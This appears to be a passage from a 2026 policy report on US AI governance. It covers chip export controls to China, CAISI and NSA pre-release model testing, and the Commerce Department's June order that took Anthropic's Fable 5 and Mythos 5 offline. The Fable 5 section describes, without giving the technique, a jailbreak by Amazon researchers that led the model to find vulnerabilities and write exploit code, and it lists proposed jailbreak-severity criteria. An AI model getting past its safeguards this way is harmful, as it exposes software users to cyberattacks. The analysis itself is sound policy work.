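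The conditions are strict on paper. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers. A US laboratory must test samples before export. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. They probably take this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

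BIS approved many more chips than China received. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes House committee records that list licenses for NVIDIA and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". An official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also describes deliveries as negligible.

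Sales then picked up for one quarter. NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the three months to October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If these were all H200s at an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, NVIDIA sold 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Reuters, however, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Those would cost at least $15 billion at the same prices, so either NVIDIA had not counted most of them as sales in that quarter or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

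On November 17, NVIDIA announced that it had stopped the shipments but gave no reason. Before then, the main obstacle seems to have been the Chinese government. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May that approved buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use domestic chips and worried about hidden vulnerabilities. In the US, Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

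### Smuggled chips, rented chips and location checks

Chinese companies have other ways to get computing power. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They inferred this from indirect evidence, including press reports of individual smuggling operations, so the range is more informative than the median. If one company had all 140,000 chips and they were as fast as H100s, it could complete the 10^26 run in about three weeks, but the chips probably went to many buyers.

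Renting is easier, and companies generally treated it as legal until November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after BIS tightened the rules on China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had recently added around three gigawatts of data center capacity, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of this to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. His figure is a podcast estimate, and some of the capacity belongs to American firms with other customers, but it suggests that the controls moved a lot of Chinese demand abroad.

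The financial forecasts for the November rule also imply a large rental market. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cut NVIDIA's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were already waiting for chips. If she is right, NVIDIA will sell just as many chips but to different customers, probably including some American developers.

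Several members of Congress want chips to report where they are. Under the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, exporters would have to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. One method uses the speed of light:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away.

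If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip quickly enough, the chip can't be in mainland China, though it could be in Kuala Lumpur rather than Singapore. The check also can't detect whether a Chinese company is renting a chip that is legally in Malaysia. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks, and NVIDIA has developed optional software for them, but the bill is not known to have become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

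### Do the controls slow China or help its chipmakers?

The best evidence that the controls hurt is how much trouble Chinese companies take to get around them. They would have little reason to pay smugglers or rent data centers in Malaysia if domestic chips were as good and plentiful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. BIS also restricts the machines that make advanced chips, which makes it harder for Chinese factories to produce substitutes.

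Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive until November 2026, argued that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Customers who can't buy from NVIDIA pay Huawei instead, and Huawei can spend the money on better chips. Programmers also get used to Huawei's software and have less reason to switch back. Huang wanted AI systems around the world to run on American technology, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), while Democrats in Congress called the H200 decision a huge mistake that would help China's military.

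The H200 case is hard to reconcile with Huang's argument. If American restrictions were the main reason for China's push to make its own chips, relaxing them should have led to large imports, but Beijing blocked most of the chips. Huang's supporters could answer that, after three years of controls, Beijing had already decided not to rely on American suppliers. That may be partly true, though China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022. The controls have probably made computing more expensive and less convenient for Chinese developers. It is much less clear whether they have hastened China's independence from NVIDIA.

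### Could the government ration chips at home?

Export law gives BIS no power to limit how many chips an American company buys for use in the United States. The H200 conditions favor American customers over Chinese ones, but they don't rank American customers against each other. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in 2025, would have given US buyers first refusal on chips bound for China and similar destinations, but it would not have capped anyone's purchases. Congress left it out of that year's final defense bill.

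The closest thing to a rationing power is the president's authority to allocate materials under section 101 of the Defense Production Act. One kind of allocation order in the Commerce Department's regulations, an "allotment", sets the maximum quantity of a material that may go to a specific use. In theory, an allotment could limit how many chips a developer uses for training.

Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must make two findings:

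- The material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense.
- The government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution so much that it causes appreciable hardship.

A president could probably make the first finding for advanced AI chips while customers are waiting for them. The second would be harder to defend, because the military needs few chips compared with the large AI companies and could get them through priority contracts. Congress also created this power to secure supplies for national defense. If a president used it to slow AI development for safety reasons, government lawyers would have to argue that keeping chips from a developer serves the same purpose.

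The government used its allocation power during the Korean War to divide steel, copper and aluminum among manufacturers, and in 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the country. Section 102 of the act also forbids businesses from hoarding more than they reasonably need of materials the president has designated as scarce. A developer that installs every chip it buys would have a good defense. No president is known to have used either section to limit purchases of AI chips.

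## Can the government test a model before release?

The government can test a frontier model before release if the developer provides it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, tests models under agreements with developers, and in June 2026 President Trump added a separate voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. He gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

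### What CAISI's testers receive

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Meta was the only main American developer without an agreement.

Under these agreements, CAISI can examine a model before and after its public release. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the new partners in May. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and training that makes a model refuse them.

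Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks without its safeguards and only 5 with them. The lower score is a better guide to what an ordinary customer could do, and the higher one to what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the filters. A tester who gets only the commercial version can't tell whether a score of 5 comes from a weak model or from a strong one whose safeguards block the tasks.

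Some of the testing can take place in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part. These specialists regularly send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI is small, so it needs help from people who know how biological weapons or attacks on power grids work.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released. The total seems to include models already on sale, so the number of pre-release tests is probably lower. If CAISI finds a serious weakness, the developer decides whether to fix it or delay the release.

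CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Renting chips for the hypothetical 10^26 training run described earlier would cost about fourteen times CAISI's annual budget. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, but CAISI also has to pay experts whom developers want to hire.

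### What Trump's June order set up

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the new process. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), it should work as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
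3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments lead the work and must consult NIST. But the bodies that the NSA's director must consult about the threshold do not include NIST or the Commerce Department. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this leaves the final decision with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The director's "determination" most naturally means the choice of threshold, but commentators generally assume that the director will also decide whether each model meets it.

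Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The partners may have the model for some time before the public does. For example, a developer could give the government access on June 1, release the model to partners on July 1 and open it to everyone on July 15. The public would then get the model 44 days after the government, and Trump set no limit on how long the partners' stage can last. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week.

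The partners' stage is based on the idea that a model good at finding software flaws helps whoever gets it first. A bank or water utility that can use the model before criminals can has a chance to find and fix its own weaknesses. Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. Many of them can't repair commercial software themselves, so he also told the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches.

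Early access is also commercially valuable. A security company that gets a new model a month before its competitors can improve its products first, so the government's role in choosing partners is more important than it may seem.

The new process overlaps with CAISI's agreements but differs in scope. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that the government may build on CAISI's existing tests.

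| | CAISI's agreements | The June 2026 process |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Commerce Department | NSA, for the threshold; three departments share the design |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Models | Those the developer agrees to submit | Those above a classified threshold, if the developer takes part |
| Access before release | As agreed with the developer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
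| Results | CAISI published some until June 2026 | Classified assessments, which agencies share with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the June process. CAISI could still test it if the developer agreed.

The Commerce Department used export controls later in June to take Anthropic's newest models offline, despite the order's clause against mandatory licensing.

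### From 90 days to 30

In early May the White House was considering a stronger system. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the options included a formal government review of all new models before they went on sale. Some officials preferred to give the government first access without the power to block a release. White House staff had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans.

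Officials and lawmakers also disagreed about which agencies should be involved. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking. He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

The draft that Trump declined to sign in May had a 90-day review period. Some in the industry reportedly wanted 14 days. The June order allowed up to 30 days, as Tom's Hardware and the privacy association IAPP noted.

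The length of the review matters because developers replace their models quickly. If a company finished a new covered model every 120 days, a full 90-day review would take up three quarters of the time before the next model was ready. A 30-day review would take up a quarter, and a 14-day review about an eighth. Developers earn most from a model while it is among the best available, so the original draft could have been very expensive for them.

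A shorter period also limits what testers can find. They can run a fixed set of hacking tasks in a day or two, but experts who probe a model by hand may still find new behavior after several weeks. Thirty days is probably enough to tell whether a model passes a benchmark, but it may not be enough to understand a model that does, particularly if several developers submit models in the same month.

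### A framework that only participants can read

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been ready by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official would not tell reporters how the government would measure a model's abilities or report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026).

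White House staff went over the framework the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini's sources described the document as a draft, so the companies may still have had some influence over it.

The White House decided to show the framework only to companies taking part in the process. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew who would count as a trusted partner, or whether an allied government could be one. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

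One known detail is that the White House told developers in August that the program would exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is a large gap because a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more useful for these models than for closed ones, which the developer can restrict later.

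The exclusion seems at odds with the NSA's ambitions. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He may not have meant testing before release, because access could also mean using a model through the developer's service or running a copy on government computers. Kosiba did not name any company that had handed over an unreleased model or make clear whether the program was fully running.

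Days after Trump signed the order in June, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, linked the instruction to growing worries that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI's earlier publications had given outsiders some idea of what the government was finding. In November 2024, for instance, it and its British counterpart published the results of their tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

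The office has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since. By October the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The office still helps write general guidance. On October 16 it published advice with the NSA and another agency on handling incidents involving AI agents, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

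In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Supporters think closer ties could bring the office more money and attention. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress its findings to please the industry. Outsiders can't check whether that is happening while the findings are secret.

As of December 2026, testing before release remains voluntary, and the White House is not known to have published the framework. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, has 120 days to send him a report covering standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report should arrive in early 2027. The six companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, which makes it less clear what the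 administration wants government testers to do.

### Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two stages, before the framework was ready. In late June it gave the model to a limited group of partners known to the government, reportedly at the government's request. It released the model to the public on July 9, after what De Mooy calls a two-week gated rollout. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the public release.

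The June order gave the government no power to require any of this. De Mooy thinks developers probably decided they would lose more by resisting than by complying, and the timing supports her. The Commerce Department had just kept Anthropic's models offline for 19 days. OpenAI had good reason to accept a two-week delay, during which some customers were already using GPT-5.6, rather than risk losing the product altogether.

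But OpenAI may have agreed to a staged release anyway. Anthropic had initially given the first version of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, only to selected companies and organizations so that they could look for weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI had the same reason to give defenders early access, and a public disaster soon after release would have hurt it more than a short wait.

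OpenAI also had federal sales to consider. GPT-5.6 became available to federal customers in August through a service the government had cleared for agencies. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to its July announcement.

The threat of an export order probably gave officials influence over the schedule, and OpenAI had little reason to resist because of the industry's existing habits. A developer would have more reason to resist a request for a three-month delay if a competitor were about to release a similar model. No developer is publicly known to have refused a request under the new arrangement, so there is little evidence of how far the government's influence extends.

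The release of GPT-5.6 also showed a gap in the order. OpenAI had to delay the public release while partners used the model, but the order's 30-day limit covers only the period before partners get access. Even if the framework had been in force, the limit would not have determined when OpenAI could release the model to everyone.

De Mooy estimated in early August that roughly 100 partner organizations had approved access, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A small security firm or university laboratory that was left out couldn't find out how to qualify.

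### How much of this needs to be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. If developers could see the tasks, they might train their models on them, even by accident, which would make the scores less informative. Publishing the tasks could also show foreign governments which software flaws the NSA knows about. If the threshold were precise and public, a company could aim just below it, as NVIDIA did with the H800.

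De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay secret, but she wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that make a model covered, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director decides. A developer could then predict before training ends whether its model will need a review. She points out that export rules have long used public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

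Hacking ability is harder to predict than the length of an encryption key, though, and the result depends heavily on how the testers run the test. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a certain system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is:

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96

The same model would almost always fail with one attempt and almost always succeed with 64. An attacker needs only one success, so testers have good reason to allow many attempts. But a developer that knew only the threshold, and not the number of attempts, could badly misjudge whether its model was covered. It can ask the government about a model in development, which helps, but the answer may come too late if it has already planned the release and promised the model to customers.

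The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the rules for taking part. When Axios asked about the rules, an official replied that their being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That isn't a security reason. A hacker would learn nothing useful from a time limit or the qualifications for a trusted partner. Officials could revise public rules as models improve, although a defender of the policy could argue that they can change private ones more quickly.

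People with quite different politics have criticized the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) criticized a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework". Tech Policy Press published a comparison of the framework with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies use some mix of public criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine.

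The Next Web went further, calling the arrangement a de facto gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. That describes the risk fairly but goes beyond the evidence so far. Developers in the program can read the framework and have commented on it. Secrecy is a bigger problem for smaller developers that the White House didn't invite, and for customers whose suppliers may delay a product without explaining why.

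### What happens when the 30 days run out?

Trump's order contains no instruction for a review that is unfinished after 30 days. Since the process is voluntary, the developer can legally release the model. In practice, a company that fears an export order might wait until officials seem satisfied. De Mooy would therefore set a maximum period and let the developer go ahead when it ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Each review would finish with one of five decisions:

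- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named law

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make reviews mandatory, but it includes a similar safeguard. The government would have 30 days to finish a review, with a possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In this respect, the bill could give developers more certainty than they have now.

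A developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake also has no formal way to appeal under the order, which says it creates no rights enforceable in court. De Mooy wants the government to give developers a written explanation, with secret details removed, and to let them appeal to a different authority. She also wants it to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would reveal little about any model's abilities, but they would show whether reviews regularly ran late.

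### Who checks the NSA's tests?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside experts, errors may go unnoticed. The NSA has also reportedly tried using versions of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This work gives the agency the expertise to judge a hacking tool, but the agency may also want to use the tool itself.

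The proposal would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are nonprofits that do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure facilities and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on money from the developers whose models they tested. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

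An extra assessor would need time and money, and 30 days is already short. The centers also wouldn't be fully independent, since many rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find a technical mistake, such as a badly designed test, but less able to challenge the agency over how much risk is acceptable, so a developer would still need somewhere else to appeal.

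The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work an organization does. This looks easier to carry out because it would disclose nothing about the classified benchmark. A hospital network or a small security company could see whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to favor politically connected companies.

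Even with both changes, the tests may miss some problems. Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and limited supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that checking only the final result is not enough. An agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, so testers need to examine every step. De Mooy warns that testing models one at a time may miss things that agents would do only in combination. What agents can do also depends on the tools and data that a customer gives them after release.

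## Can the government stop a model that is already on sale?

The Commerce Department has done so once. In June 2026 it used export law to bar foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone. The department lifted the restriction before any court ruled on it, so nobody knows whether the government would win if a developer refused.

### Three weeks in June

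Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a copy obtained by Bloomberg. Lutnick told Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It shut off both models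 for all customers that evening but kept its older ones running.

Company engineers met Commerce officials on June 15, and the two sides then talked daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He allowed a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

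Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models on June 30, and customers began to get Fable 5 back on July 1. Some accounts say the standoff lasted 18 days, counting to the end of the legal restriction, while others say 19, counting to the return of the service. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it down to two weeks.

### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

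Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company. The same kind of letter had stopped NVIDIA's H20 sales in 2025. BIS sends these letters privately, and they take effect immediately. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter also covered people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a Canadian colleague in the same office, export law treats this as an export to Canada. "Foreign person" generally means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including people working in the United States on temporary visas, and also covers companies incorporated abroad.

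A chip company can obey such a letter fairly easily because it knows its customers and can stop shipping to some of them. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. A user's internet address can suggest that she is in Chicago, but it doesn't show whether she is American or French. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by cutting off every user.

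Lutnick had not prohibited Americans from using the models. A developer that had already checked its customers' passports could have kept serving US citizens and permanent residents, so identity checks would partly protect a developer from another letter. But they would be expensive and unpopular for a consumer product, and the developer would still lose its foreign customers.

Three days after the shutdown, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a ban on foreign employees could also keep out researchers needed to fix the weakness that worried the government.

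### How dangerous was the weakness?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why he thought so.

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had found a way around some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

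Anthropic gave a very different account that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known.

Anthropic published its own tests on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested could also write code to exploit the one vulnerability, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is older and much smaller than Fable 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had meanwhile signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

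Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. But if the tests were accurate, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from doing what the Amazon researchers had done. A hacker could have switched to GPT-5.5, which the government left alone, or to Kimi, whose developer is in China and doesn't need an American license to offer it.

The tests don't show how much more the jailbreak could have unlocked. A method that achieves little in one experiment might work on harder tasks, and Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special hacking abilities and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

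Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, but when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing office. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought so and still considered the remaining risk too high. Its testers may also have disagreed with Lutnick, or he may have acted before they finished. The department has not published an assessment that would show which of these happened.

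Part of the difficulty is that the industry has no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
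- How easily can other people find or obtain the technique?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first question. Officials may not want to rely on a scale that developers wrote for themselves, but they could use the same questions to explain why one jailbreak justifies withdrawing a product and another doesn't.

### The first legal ground: emerging technology

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The section lists notice to an individual company as an example of an interim control, so the control can take the form of an is-informed letter.

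The weakness is in the step before the letter, where the act requires the government to identify these technologies through an interagency process with public comment. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

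Kessler later said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments help review license applications, but that BIS doesn't necessarily consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter. He may be right about the letter, but that doesn't establish that the government had already identified models like Fable 5 as an emerging technology. In 2018, BIS asked for public comment on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. It never followed this with a general control on language models, so the government would have had to stretch an old and very broad list to cover them.

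### The second legal ground: foreign military intelligence

The other provision was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), thinks public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for this concern. The firm is more doubtful about the letter's scope. The regulation covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick required a license for every foreign person, so a Canadian hospital needed one just as a Russian intelligence agency did. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for this. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory.

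The government's best answer is that users of an online service can easily disguise who they are. A Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Canada, which is much simpler than smuggling a rack of chips. That is a reasonable argument for extending the license requirement beyond the listed countries, but it is less convincing for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company could identify. The letter also left Americans free to use the model, though an American could have passed its answers to a foreign government.

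### What exactly would Anthropic have exported?

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something the regulations cover. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control.

| Target | Who would need permission | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone sending the file abroad or giving foreign employees access to it | Well, because the file contains the technology itself |
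| Certain answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Anyone providing those answers to a foreigner | Possibly, if an answer counts as controlled information |
| Any use of the model | Anyone offering the service to foreigners | Poorly, because BIS has long treated remote use differently |

Customers use the model over the internet and never receive its weights, so controlling the weights would have had little effect on them. But Lutnick's wording covered the models as a whole, which Anthropic understood to include ordinary use.

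Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required for the "development, production or use" of another item. Instructions for building a missile engine qualify, for example. Lutnick did not name the items that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would help someone develop or use. The definition mentions "models", but BIS had included that word by 1996, long before companies sold access to language models.

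Rozenshtein suggests that the government could focus on the models' answers. If Fable 5 wrote code needed to operate a controlled hacking tool, that code might count as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning particular answers. Most of what the letter blocked was also harmless. If a Canadian lawyer had asked Fable 5 to summarize a contract, the answer would not have been useful for a cyberattack.

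### Is using a model over the internet an export?

BIS had answered a similar question about cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the software's technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. BIS had reasoned in much the same way about rented computing power. According to WilmerHale, it said a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

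A 2016 BIS rule also weakens the case for the letter. Under the rule, a company "releases" technology only by revealing it, and the possibility that someone could access it is not enough. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the model's weights, source code or design.

The Commerce Department could reply that giving customers access to a model is close to giving them the technology, because a determined user can extract much of what makes the model valuable. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of doing this.

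*Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing an AI model's answers to object code, the translated version of a programmer's source code that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes work backward from object code to source code, but BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly just because someone might learn from them with enough effort.

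This comparison is useful for foreigners in the United States but less so for customers abroad, because sending object code to another country is an ordinary export that may need a license. For those customers, the three advisory opinions are the better argument. They do not bind a court, and BIS can change its position, but it would then have to explain why the same kind of online access had become an export.

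*Harvard Law Review* also raises the exception for published software, most of which export law does not control. This looks like one of the weaker arguments against the letter, because although millions of people could use Fable 5, Anthropic had not given any of them a copy. The company could not easily have claimed both that its customers never received the software and that it had published the software to them.

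Rozenshtein called the government's legal position plausible on June 15, before the text of the letter was public. *Harvard Law Review*, which had the text, called it "novel and uncertain". The second judgment seems more accurate for ordinary customers. The government would have had a much better case if it had restricted only the weights, but Fable 5 could then have stayed on sale.

### The law that Congress hasn't passed

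Congress has been considering giving BIS power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items and punish companies that provided it without one. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before. They said the existing export act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

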